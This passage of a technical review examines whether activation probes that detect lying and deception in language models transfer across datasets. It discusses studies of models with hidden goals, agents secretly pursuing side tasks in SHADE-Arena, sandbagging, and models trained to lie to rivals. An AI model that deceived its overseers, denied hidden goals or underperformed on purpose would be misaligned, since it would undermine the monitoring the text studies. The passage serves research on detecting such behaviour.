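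In the obedience test, the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer follows it. For example, the model is told to add 7 and 6 and give the result in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)" with "[11]". The earlier probes in the table tended to rank the obedient wrong answer as more truthful. This could also explain why they struggled with personas, because a model told to play a flat-earther disobeys the prompt when it answers truthfully.

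The new probe's training data includes yes/no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, so obedience and truth conflict in part of the data. This makes a perfect score on the obedience test unsurprising. The score of 0.976 on personas is more informative because the training data contains no personas. It shows that one linear direction can identify false answers in both simple statements and role-play, so the earlier probes' failures don't show that the network encodes false answers differently in the two settings.

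Other confounds may remain. In a Gemma 4 model, the "Did you lie?" probe scored nearly perfectly on the obedience test and on tests of two other confounds, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt.

### One general probe or several specific ones

Natarajan and colleagues argue that developers should match probes to the form of deception they want to detect. They wrote pairs of honest and dishonest instructions for 16 forms, such as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure. They trained a probe on each pair using Gemma-2-9B and tested the probes on ten datasets.

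| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe | 0.721 |
| Best specific probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

Probes trained on the target datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so even the best specific probes scored about 0.2 lower on average.

The best specific probe was chosen by its score on the target data, which is a form of adaptation and inflates the result. When each dataset was split in half, the probe that scored best on one half also scored best on the other 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so part of the advantage is real.

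They also tested cases where the form of deception was known in advance. For each form, they told the model either to use it or not to, in different words from the training instructions. The matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases and ranked among the top three in eight. But the training and test data both contained instructions describing the same behaviour, so the probe may have been responding to the instruction rather than the deception.

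The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance, while the subject of the training facts explained only 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive, but a probe that detects the instruction itself would give the same pattern.

The standard probe scored 0.374 on known facts from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie. Many of its prompts give the model a role that calls for lying. In one example, the model speaks for Boeing, and the standard probe flagged its truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond to telling the truth when the role calls for a lie. This resembles the obedience confound. If so, a specific probe might do better because it depends less on obedience, even if the network uses the same variable for several forms of deception.

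### From instructed to spontaneous deception

If instructions act as a shortcut, probes should transfer better from spontaneous to instructed deception than the other way round. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) tested both directions in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every prompt described a scenario and gave the model a relevant fact. The instructed version added an instruction to be honest or deceptive. The spontaneous version added only an incentive to deceive, and another language model judged whether the response was deceptive. The table gives AUROC.

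| Trained on | Tested on instructed | Tested on spontaneous |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous | 0.999 | 0.981 |

The transfer gap is 0.001 on instructed deception and 0.063 on spontaneous deception, which is what we would expect if the instructed data contained a shortcut. The 0.063 may understate the gap, because the 0.918 comes from the best combination of token positions for training and testing. Luikham offers other explanations for the asymmetry. Spontaneous deception may leave subtler traces, so that a probe able to detect them also detects more obvious deception, or the noisier labels may have kept the probe from relying on features specific to one setting.

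Transfer was much worse when the classifier also had to distinguish fabrication from omission. After training on instructed responses, it correctly identified 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions, but 99.5% of honest responses. The classifier rarely labelled a spontaneous response as deceptive, so a shift in scores may explain part of the failure.

GPT-5 mini wrote all of these datasets in the same scenario format, which makes transfer easier than on *Liars' Bench*. Similar conditions may contribute to the transfer in *Rift* (2026), where a probe trained on English lies reached an AUROC of 1.000 on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Translation removes English vocabulary as a cue but can leave the reason for lying unchanged. The paper also reports transfer to another way of eliciting lies and to other model families.

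### Fine-tuning a whole model as a lie detector

A linear probe may be too simple to learn a general concept of lying. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, which Anthropic published, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tried a detector far more flexible than a linear probe. They fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to read a conversation and answer whether the assistant had lied. Fine-tuning changes the network itself, so the results don't show how the original network represents lying.

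The researchers collected about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 settings. They trained detectors on half the types of lies and tested them on the other half. The detectors' AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but reached only 0.70–0.75 on new types, barely better than asking the original model. Adding more types of lies to the training data did not help.

Transfer worked best between similar settings. Detectors trained on a model denying that it could handle ASCII text also worked when a model deliberately played chess badly, and detectors for one kind of sycophancy worked fairly well on other kinds. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. A more flexible detector can therefore still learn the features of its training settings.

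The labels were uncertain as well. When GPT-5 reviewed them with information about how each example was made, about 25% changed overall and 46% changed for one kind of sycophancy. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some of the supposed lies came from models that had no access to the real reason for their answer, or whose beliefs had changed with the role they were playing.

### A larger dataset with a narrower label

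Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, found much broader transfer. Their FIBS dataset contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of tasks. Its label covers only statements that the model believes to be false. To avoid establishing a particular model's beliefs, they used training examples in which the conversation itself shows whether the statement is false.

In about three quarters of the transcripts, a user asks a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The label applies to the reply:

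| Original answer | Reply to the question | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Yes | Honest |
| Truthful | No | Falsehood |
| Deceptive | Yes | Falsehood |
| Deceptive | No | Honest |

This is a crossed design, so neither the original answer nor the word "Yes" predicts the label on its own. In most tests, the researchers append a similar question and subtract the probe's score for one reply from its score for the other. The subtraction cancels anything in the context that affects both scores equally.

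One target was SHADE-Arena, in which an AI agent works on an ordinary task while secretly pursuing another. The best probe detected the secret actions with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that monitored the agent's actions as text. The researchers tested linear probes averaged over several layers and three more flexible kinds. On most of the larger models, all four kinds scored within 0.05 of one another, but on Kimi K3 the linear probes scored 0.89 and the two best kinds scored 0.98.

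The probes also detected lies that could not be identified from the transcript alone. In eight models fine-tuned to have a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, the most flexible probe was tested on separating denials of the real goal from denials of goals the model did not have. Its AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, and the median over all eight was 0.908. However, comparing the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No" after the follow-up question gave a median AUROC of 0.913. For hidden goals, the probe may therefore read little more than the answer the model was inclined to give.

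The study doesn't identify why its probes transferred so well. Performance on SHADE-Arena kept improving up to about 153,000 training examples, but all 28 families were present at every size, so this doesn't measure the benefit of variety. The follow-up question also makes the target look more like the source. The researchers used a more specific question for another agent benchmark because the general one caused false alarms there, and they used the target data to set the thresholds for recall. Both choices adapt the method to the target, although on the larger Qwen models the choice of question changed the AUROC on SHADE-Arena by at most 0.06.

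### What counts as the same label

The word "deception" can refer to stating a falsehood, intending to mislead or playing a dishonest part. These often occur together, but not always.

| Response | States a falsehood | Intends to mislead | Plays a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model acting as a deceptive person begins a true statement | No | Unclear | Yes |
| A model acting as a flat-earther says that the Earth is flat | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
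| A model acting as a spokesperson leaves out a known defect | No | Yes | Yes |
| A model denies a hidden goal that it knows it has | Yes | Yes | No |

The first row describes the positive examples in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' main training set. A probe can learn to classify these examples perfectly without detecting whether a statement is false. Testing it on *Liars' Bench*, where a lie has to contradict a belief, changes both the setting and what the label means. Conversely, omissions like the spokesperson's are not a fair test of a probe for falsehoods, because it should not detect them.

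Intentions are especially hard to label. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares some deceptive behaviour to a stick insect's camouflage, which misleads predators without the insect planning it. A model might likewise give a false answer by reflex. To show that it deceives strategically, researchers would need to know how it behaves in other situations.

A probe's score depends on how a lie is defined. In von Klinski and colleagues' persona data, the character's belief is always the opposite of the assistant's, so defining a lie by the character's belief would reverse every label and raise the AUROC of the probe based on "Did you lie?" from 0.328 to 0.672. Obedience is a better explanation for this than the probe reading the character's beliefs. The probe scored 0.141 on the obedience test. In a separate test, where a character privately held a false belief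 but had no instruction to express it, the probe scored 0.993 with lies defined by the assistant's belief.

A difference in definition is more plausible for one model in the FIBS study. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to promote a fictional cloud company to business customers and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. The probe detected its denials to business customers with an AUROC of 0.997. When free users asked about the same goal, the AUROC fell to 0.75, and the probe caught only 2% of the denials at a 2% false-positive rate. The researchers suggest that the model's role with free users does not include a belief that it has the goal. If a lie must contradict the belief active in the conversation, it may be correct to score these denials as honest. A developer who wants to find hidden goals before release would still count them as missed.

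## Transfer after recalibration, new labels or feature selection

Several of the deception studies adjusted their probes to the target data, for example by choosing a new threshold or the best of 16 probes. A probe that fails at first often does well after such an adjustment. How strong this is as evidence about the source probe depends on how much target information the adjustment used. The table lists the common kinds of adjustment, from those that use the least target information to those that use the most.

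| Adaptation | Target information | What a recovered score implies |
|---|---|---|
| Re-centring and rescaling | Unlabelled examples | After correction for a shift or stretch, the source direction separates the target's classes |
| Moving the threshold | Enough labels to set one number | The source direction already separated the target's classes |
| Refitting from the source weights | A few labels | The tasks share structure only if a probe trained from nothing on the same labels does worse |
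| Choosing features | Enough labels to compare many subsets | Some part of what the probe learned on the source works on the target |
| Full retraining | All available labels | The activations contain the information |

### Shifts and thresholds

Re-centring subtracts the target's average activation m from every target activation. The probe's score becomes

w·(h − m) + b = (w·h + b) − w·m

Re-centring shifts every score by the same amount, so it only moves the threshold and leaves AUROC unchanged. It needs no labels, but it can do harm if the two tasks have different shares of positive examples. Suppose scores average +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones in both tasks, with a standard deviation of 1, but only 10% of the target statements are true. The average target score is −0.8, so re-centring raises the false statements' average to −0.2. The probe then classifies 42% of them as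 true, up from 16%.

Rescaling each entry separately, or matching the correlations between entries, also changes the probe's direction, so it can change AUROC. Such alignment works well when the model changes and the task stays the same. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), researchers used 2,000 unlabelled pairs of activations to move a sentiment probe from a 70-million-parameter Pythia language model to a 410-million-parameter one. The transferred probe reached an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.885 for a probe trained on the larger model. Two different tasks don't supply matching pairs like these, which may be one reason alignment failed between the question sets in the Gemma-3 study. Even between models, unlabelled text from the right domain may add little. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), it raised average transfer by a further 0.02.

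With labels from the new task, a researcher can set the threshold directly. Changing the threshold doesn't change AUROC, so if accuracy recovers and beats a constant guess, the source direction was sound and only the threshold was wrong. Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, trained a probe to detect whether a video-language model has already seen the part of a video that answers a question. They tested it on 42 videos from a different benchmark with its own definition of the label.

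At the original threshold, the probe called 99.3% of the video windows ready but was right on only 13.8% of all windows, so just 13–15% of them were ready. Always answering "not ready" would therefore be right about 86% of the time. A new threshold based on eight target videos raised the probe's accuracy to 86.5%, about the same as that constant guess. Ben-Ami and colleagues point out that even the best possible threshold beats a constant guess by at most 2.8 percentage points.

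The AUROC is better evidence of transfer. The probe trained on the source task scored 0.748, and one trained on the target task scored 0.832. Elapsed time scored 0.451 and the model's confidence 0.350, so a probe that relied on either would have ranked the windows worse than chance.

A threshold can transfer badly to some domains even when average AUROC barely drops. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports tests on all 380 ordered pairs of 20 domains. AUROC averaged 0.943 across domains and 0.952 within them. A threshold with a false-positive rate of 5% in one domain had a median rate of 7% in the others, but the rate was at least 26% in the worst 5% of cases.

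A new threshold could not restore the performance of Schwarz's probes, because their AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, fell on the matched requests. On three further sets of matched requests, AUROC was 0.17–0.34 below the source score in all 15 comparisons.

### Refitting with a few labels

When a researcher starts from a probe's source weights and refits them on k labeled target examples, a better score may come entirely from the new labels. A fair comparison also requires training a second probe from scratch on the same examples and plotting both scores as k grows. Only the difference between the curves is evidence that the tasks share structure.

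A simple model shows how the curves behave. Let each activation have d entries with independent noise, and let the two class averages lie two standard deviations apart. Let c be the cosine between the source direction and the best direction for the target. The researcher estimates the target direction from the k labelled examples, half from each class, by subtracting one class average from the other. Adding the source direction in the best proportion gives a probe whose cosine α with the best direction is approximately

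α² / (1 − α²) = c² / (1 − c²) + k/d

The first term on the right is the contribution from the source, and the second is the contribution from the target labels. The probe's AUROC is Φ(√2·α). For a probe that starts from scratch, c is zero.

The numbers below are an illustration, not measurements. They assume 1,000 entries and a source direction with c = 0.6.

| Target labels | Started from source | Started from nothing | Difference |
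|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.802 | 0.500 | 0.302 |
| 100 | 0.814 | 0.665 | 0.149 |
| 1,000 | 0.865 | 0.841 | 0.024 |
| 10,000 | 0.912 | 0.911 | 0.001 |

If the source shared nothing with the target, the adapted probe's curve would match the third column. The probe would still improve from 0.500 to 0.841 with 1,000 labels, so a researcher who plotted only this curve might wrongly credit the source. With 10,000 labels the two probes are almost equal, so a researcher who compared them only at that point might wrongly conclude that the source direction was not useful.

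*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* compares two ways of training a probe to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm. One probe trained on synthetic conversations and then on examples from the evaluation datasets. The other trained only on evaluation examples. With few evaluation examples, the first probe did much better. Its advantage shrank as the number of evaluation examples grew but had not disappeared at 256.

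The synthetic and real conversations therefore share something that helps the probe, though it need not be the stakes themselves. GPT-4o labelled both sets, so the probe could have learned patterns in how GPT-4o assigns labels. The probe also classified a harmless question about leaving through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". A cue like this could cause the gap between the two curves if it occurs in both kinds of data.

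*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports that probes for false model outputs averaged 0.703 after adaptation with 500 examples from a new dataset, compared with 0.931 for probes trained within each dataset. The paper describes this as rapid recovery. Without the score of a probe trained on only the same 500 examples, we can't tell whether the source data helped, hurt or made no difference.

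### Searching for components that transfer

A researcher can use target data to choose which features a source-trained probe receives, rather than to refit the probe's weights. Yoo and Skapars (2026) did this with principal components in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. Each component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the ones before it. Keeping the top 100 replaces each activation with 100 coordinates.

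They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' role-play scenarios and tested them on three other datasets from the same study. In Insider Trading Report, the model chooses whether to admit in a report that it used inside information. In Insider Trading Confirm, it has already hidden this and must answer a direct question about it. The third dataset is Sandbagging.

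The source-trained probe scored 0.706 on Report, 0.874 on Confirm and 0.606 on Sandbagging. Probes trained on the targets, using the 100 components, scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The paper doesn't say which target each of these three scores belongs to, but if it follows its usual order of datasets, 0.936 is for Report and 0.950 is for Confirm. The activations therefore contained enough information for a probe to score at least 0.869 on every target, but the source-trained probe missed much of that information on Report and Sandbagging.

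Yoo and Skapars then searched for a better set of components. Starting with none, they tried adding each of the 100 in turn, training a probe on the source data each time and measuring its AUROC on labelled target examples. They kept the component that helped most and repeated the process until no addition raised AUROC by more than 0.001. On average, the search kept 15 components for Report, 8 for Confirm and 14 for Sandbagging. They ran it on four fifths of the target data and scored the probe on the remaining fifth.

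| Source-trained probe | Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activation entries | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen by the search | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |

With the searched components, the source-trained probe came within 0.01 of the target-trained score on Report and within 0.04 on Sandbagging. On Confirm, where transfer was already good, the choice of components made little difference. On the two harder targets, the same number of components chosen by variance did far worse, so fitting fewer weights doesn't explain the gains.

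Yoo and Skapars treat the search's score as an upper bound on transfer because the search uses target labels. A developer with no examples of the new kind of deception could not run the search.

The search could also produce a high score if the two tasks shared nothing. A source-trained probe gives each component a positive or negative weight. Even if these signs were random with respect to the target, about half would be right by chance, and a search with target labels can find them. Suppose every component separates the target classes by 0.3 standard deviations and the source weights have equal size but random signs. All 100 together would score about 0.5, but 14 with the right sign would reach

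Φ(14 × 0.3 / √28) = 0.79

Some of the paper's other results fit this explanation. Choosing the components that a target-trained probe weighted most heavily gave a below-chance score on Sandbagging, which could happen if the source data gave some of them the wrong sign. When Yoo and Skapars ran the search on each full target dataset, only five components appeared in more than one of the three sets, compared with about four expected for random sets of the same sizes. One of the five mainly contrasts language about medical leave with language about project status. Repeating the search with shuffled source labels would show how much of the improvement selection alone can produce.

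The components that a language model chose are better evidence, because it chose them without target data. GPT-5-mini read the eight source examples with the highest values on each component and the eight with the lowest. It described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 that scored 6 in both runs. Keeping these 19 closed 78% of the gap between the original and searched scores on Report, but only 25% on Sandbagging.

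The source data therefore contained a direction that transfers well to Report without target labels. That direction may not represent deception, however. Two of the components that GPT-5-mini rated highest distinguish denying or deflecting from giving details, and honest people also deny things. The experiment covers one model and one source dataset, and Report contains only 61 deceptive responses.

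### Coordinates built from personas

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, took their directions from separate data rather than the source dataset. They had Llama 3.2-3B answer ten questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, as seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker, and as the default assistant. They averaged the activations for each character to get its persona vector. The first principal component of these vectors cleanly separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones.

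They then trained probes on ordinary deception datasets, using only each activation's coordinates along the first three persona components. They did the same for sycophancy, with characters such as a flatterer and a critic. Each behaviour had five datasets. These probes transferred better between most pairs of datasets than probes on the full activations, especially where transfer had been weakest, but some scored lower within a single dataset. The three coordinates may leave out cues that help on only one dataset, which would explain both changes.

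A probe with three inputs also has far fewer weights to fit, which can improve transfer by itself. Mahadik and Skapars therefore plotted comparisons with random directions and with principal components of the datasets' own activations. In the text, they claim an improvement only over full activations. The sycophancy results are also uncertain because the test sets contain 22 to 40 examples. With 20 examples per class, the AUROC of an uninformative probe has a standard error of 0.09.

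The probes were trained without target labels, but target scores may have influenced the design. Mahadik and Skapars explored several other families of deceptive characters. If they compared those families by how well the probes transferred, choosing the persona was a form of adaptation. The components may also reflect how far the model has moved from its ordinary role, since the default assistant is close to the honest characters.

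### Full retraining and negative scores

Full retraining produces a target-trained probe, which, unlike a probe trained on both tasks together, can use a direction unrelated to the source probe's. Its success therefore shows only that the information is present. For example, *Decision Boundaries Matter* (2026), a study of fake-image detection, reports that linear probes trained on each of 14 target domains averaged an AUROC of 0.98. The paper presents this as a measure of the information that remains linearly accessible, not as a score that adaptation without labels could achieve.

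The same caution applies when a transferred probe does extremely badly. Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026), in *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, studied Toto, a model that forecasts measurements from computer systems, such as how long requests take. They trained a probe to predict coordination, which is high when the measurements in a group are about to move in the same direction. When they applied the probe unchanged to other data, the average R² was −0.938 on one collection of 11 datasets and −17.668 on another of four.

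Both scores are worse than always guessing the average. Mavani and colleagues conclude only that the fitted weights and standardisation did not transfer to the new data. They say that only a probe refitted on that data could test whether Toto's activations contain information about coordination in it.

The definition of R² shows why:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the true values)

If every prediction is too high by q standard deviations of the true values, R² is 1 − q². A constant error of 4.3 standard deviations would give an R² of about −17.5, although subtracting that error from every prediction would make them all exact.

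Such an offset can produce a negative R² even without a change of task. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), probes predicted the frequency of words and word pairs. When the average true value was far from zero, the probe's constant could not reach it within the available training steps. R² fell to between −1.57 and −2.75 in the smaller of two Pythia models, but the correlation between predictions and true values hardly changed. Reporting the correlation for Toto's transferred probe would similarly help distinguish an offset or a change of scale from a loss of signal.

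A refitted probe might still find little. On the original data, a probe for coordination in MOMENT, another forecasting model, explained only 9% of the variation, compared with 7% for a probe given six simple statistics of the input.

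## Comparing, erasing and steering along probe directions

Full retraining gives each task its own probe. A researcher can instead train one probe on many tasks together and see whether a single direction works for all of them. Experiments of this kind on truth have led some researchers to think that language models have a general truth direction, and others to think that each task has its own.

### Leaving the target out or training on it

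In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), Liu, Chen and colleagues first tested a probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the probe was right on 82% of held-out TruthfulQA items but on only 54% of items in eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. They then trained a probe on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested it on the same eight datasets, which belong to three other kinds of task. Average accuracy rose to 69%. Ten examples from each training dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of the training data mattered more than the number of examples.

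Some of this improvement may come from probes detecting which answers GPT-4-turbo wrote. Liu and colleagues used it to write convincing wrong answers for datasets that supply only right ones, including TriviaQA, so a probe could do fairly well on several datasets this way.

Azizian and colleagues found much less transfer. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was right, using seven question sets that covered general facts, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred among the sets of general facts but usually did poorly elsewhere. When the researchers trained a probe on six sets and tested it on the seventh, performance still dropped sharply, whichever set they held out. A more flexible classifier that combined 16 small networks did no better, even when they used the target set to choose its settings. But one probe trained on all seven sets performed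 almost as well as seven probes trained on one set each.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four. The five kinds were definitional, empirical, logical, fictional (such as "Peter Pan can fly") and ethical.

Two further datasets concern lying. For sycophantic lying, the researchers recorded the model's answer to a science question, then asked again, adding a message from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a certain answer. The model lies if it switches to the user's answer. In the honest examples, the user prefers the answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the user in both classes, so a probe can't use agreement to tell them apart.

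In the expectation-inverted dataset, the researchers prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers labelled the true statements as lies.

Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55 on both lying datasets. Probes trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. This score is below chance because the labels are inverted, so a probe that reads literal truth learns the opposite sign from this dataset. Reversing its scores turns 0.28 into 0.72. A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best single probe.

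| Study and target | Target left out of training | Target included |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, eight datasets | 69% accuracy | 79% accuracy |
| Azizian and colleagues, seven question sets | Far below the target-trained probe | Slightly below the target-trained probe |
| *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, sycophantic lying | AUROC about 0.55 | About equal to the target-trained probe |

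The results agree more than the conclusions do. A probe does well on a target when its training data includes that target, and worse when it doesn't. Success in the last column requires only a direction that fits all the training tasks, while success in the middle column requires one that also works on a task not used to choose it.

### What a joint probe may have found

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, joint training finds one direction that separates true from false, or honest from dishonest, in every dataset. The paper treats this as proof that domain-general truth directions exist, but the direction need not correspond to a single variable in the network.

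For each task, let u be the vector from the average false activation to the average true one. If no task's u is a linear combination of the others, there is a weight vector w with w·u = 1 for every task. With ten datasets and 8,192 entries per activation, such a w almost certainly exists, however the network represents truth. The noise along w then determines the probe's accuracy.

Suppose activations have three entries, and a network stores truth in a different entry for each of three tasks. Every entry has independent noise, and in each task the averages for true and false statements lie four standard deviations apart.

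| Probe weights | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), trained on A | 0.998 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1, 0), trained on A and B | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1, 1), trained on all three | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.949 |

The last probe scores 0.949 on every task, although no two tasks share a variable. Adding a task to the training data improves the probe only on that task. If the tasks shared a variable, the probe trained on A and B would also work on C.

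Azizian and colleagues found direct support for this possibility when they added up the weights of the seven separate probes, without further training, and the sum did about as well as the jointly trained probe. They argue that the separate directions must be nearly orthogonal, because overlapping ones would interfere. But directions interfere only if they point in conflicting ways, and seven copies of the same direction would also add up to a probe that works. The result therefore shows only that a joint probe could be a sum of task-specific directions. The failures on left-out tasks are better evidence against a single shared direction.

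In another test, the target probe was a weighted combination of the six other probes, with the weights chosen using target labels. It still did worse than an ordinary probe trained on the target task, so part of the target's best direction lies outside the space the other six span. The target direction need not be orthogonal to that space, since a direction at 45 degrees to it would also lose accuracy.

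The lying datasets further limit what the joint probe in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* can be reading. A probe that reads literal truth labels the expectation-inverted examples backwards, and one that reads whether the model did what the user expected can't separate the sycophancy examples, because the model agrees with the user in both classes. A broader variable for honesty might work on every dataset, but so might a sum of narrower features.

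*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives an extreme example of the contrast between held-out and joint training. In a simple game, a model sees a secret number, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Training with rewards made Gemma-2-9B lie to rivals every time. A probe trained to read the secret number from conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, while a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

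The secret number matches the answer the model should give an ally and is the opposite of the answer it should give a rival, so only the joint training data can separate the number from the answer. Jayabahu cautions that the joint probe also had about twice as many training examples, and that it may read a copy of the number retained from the prompt.

### Ordinary and Mahalanobis cosine similarity

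Researchers also compare probes directly through their weights. The ordinary cosine between two weight vectors is

cos(w₁, w₂) = w₁·w₂ / (‖w₁‖‖w₂‖)

Two directions with a cosine of 0 are orthogonal (perpendicular). Azizian and colleagues found cosines below 0.5 for most pairs of tasks and describe these directions as nearly orthogonal, which is a loose use of the term because a cosine of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees. In their main model, which has 3,584 entries per activation, two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

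Probes with more similar weights also transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59, so weight similarity accounted for about 35% of the variation in transfer. Sparse probes, which use only a few entries, had less than 15% of those entries in common for most pairs of tasks. This is weaker evidence of separate variables than it seems, because when several entries carry the same information, a sparse probe may pick any one of them, and two tasks can end up with different entries by accident.

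The ordinary cosine ignores how much the activations vary along each direction. If an entry hardly changes from one example to the next, its weight has almost no effect on the probe's ranking. The Mahalanobis cosine corrects for this with the covariance matrix Σ of the target activations:

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

The numerator of this fraction is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the target data, and the denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore the correlation between the two sets of scores.

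For example, suppose the first entry of an activation has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated.

| First probe | Second probe | Ordinary cosine | Mahalanobis cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | (1, −5) | −0.92 | 0.995 |
| (0.1, 1) | (−0.1, 1) | 0.98 | −0.98 |

The probes in the first row have nearly opposite weights but give almost the same ranking, because their weights differ on an entry that barely varies. The probes in the second row have similar weights on that entry but different weights on the entry that mostly determines the ranking.

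The activations in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* vary mainly along fewer than 200 of 8,192 dimensions, so thousands of a probe's weights have little effect on its scores. Most pairs of probes had an ordinary cosine near zero, including pairs with excellent transfer, such as definitional to empirical truth (0.99), and pairs with poor transfer, such as sycophancy to definitional truth (0.60). Across all pairs, the ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variation in transfer scores, and the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98%.

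Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how probes acquire large weights that have little to do with the property. They studied regression probes, which predict a number instead of a class. Along each principal component of the activations, the weight is

weight = covariance with the target variable / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. In a finite sample, even an unrelated component has a small covariance with the target variable by chance. Without a penalty, the probe divides this covariance by the component's variance. An unrelated component with a hundredth of the spread then typically gets a hundred times the weight.

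Their example uses probes for the birth year of well-known people in Llama-2-7B. They compared each probe's direction with a reference direction chosen for its effect on the model's answers. The unpenalised probe was 84.7 degrees from the reference, and a penalised probe was 26.3 degrees from it. The two probes must therefore be at least 58 degrees apart, a cosine of at most 0.52, although they had the same data and labels. A cosine in this range between probes for two different tasks is therefore weak evidence that the network uses separate variables. The calculation doesn't apply exactly to the logistic probes common in truth research.

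Probes can also transfer at least partly when the cosines between their directions are low. When Poulis and colleagues tested their original probes on city statements with the added question about correctness, scores dropped sharply only at certain layers, even though the two sets of directions were almost perpendicular.

### Why the second measure predicts so well

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, derive the relation between this similarity and AUROC. Let s be the distance between the average scores that the source probe gives the two target classes, measured in standard deviations of the noise. As in the two-coordinate example, normally distributed scores give

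AUROC = Φ(s / √2)

If the classes are also equally large and the target-trained probe separates them very widely, the Mahalanobis cosine between the two probes is approximately

cos_Σ = s / √(s² + 4)

| s | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.45 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

AUROC and cos_Σ level off similarly as s grows. The relationship between them is nearly linear, AUROC ≈ 0.5 + 0.56 × cos_Σ, but flattens at high values of cos_Σ.

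The expression s / √(s² + 4) is also the correlation between the source probe's scores and the target labels. A target-trained probe that separates the classes almost perfectly gives scores that closely follow the labels, so comparing the source probe with it is much like testing the source probe on the target labels. This makes the near-perfect prediction less surprising. The measure can't predict transfer to a task without labels, because computing it requires a probe trained on that task.

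Ying and colleagues estimated the similarity on half of each target dataset and measured AUROC on the other half. They repeated the comparison in three models and three groups of datasets.

| Datasets and model | R², Mahalanobis cosine | R², ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Truth, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Truth, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Truth, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.994 | 0.656 |
| Gender classification, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.976 | 0.723 |
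| General language tasks, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.936 | 0.057 |

The general language tasks include judging the sentiment of reviews and the topic of news articles, which have no obvious concept in common. The relation holds there too, because it depends on how linear scores behave, not on what the probes read. A high Mahalanobis cosine, like a high transfer score, could come from a shared confound.

The relation weakens when its assumptions fail. R² on the truth datasets fell to 0.79 when the direction between the class averages replaced a logistic regression probe. R² fell to 0.84 in simulations with very unequal classes. Ignoring the correlations between entries, while keeping each entry's variance, lowered R² to 0.002 on the general language tasks.

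### Base and chat models

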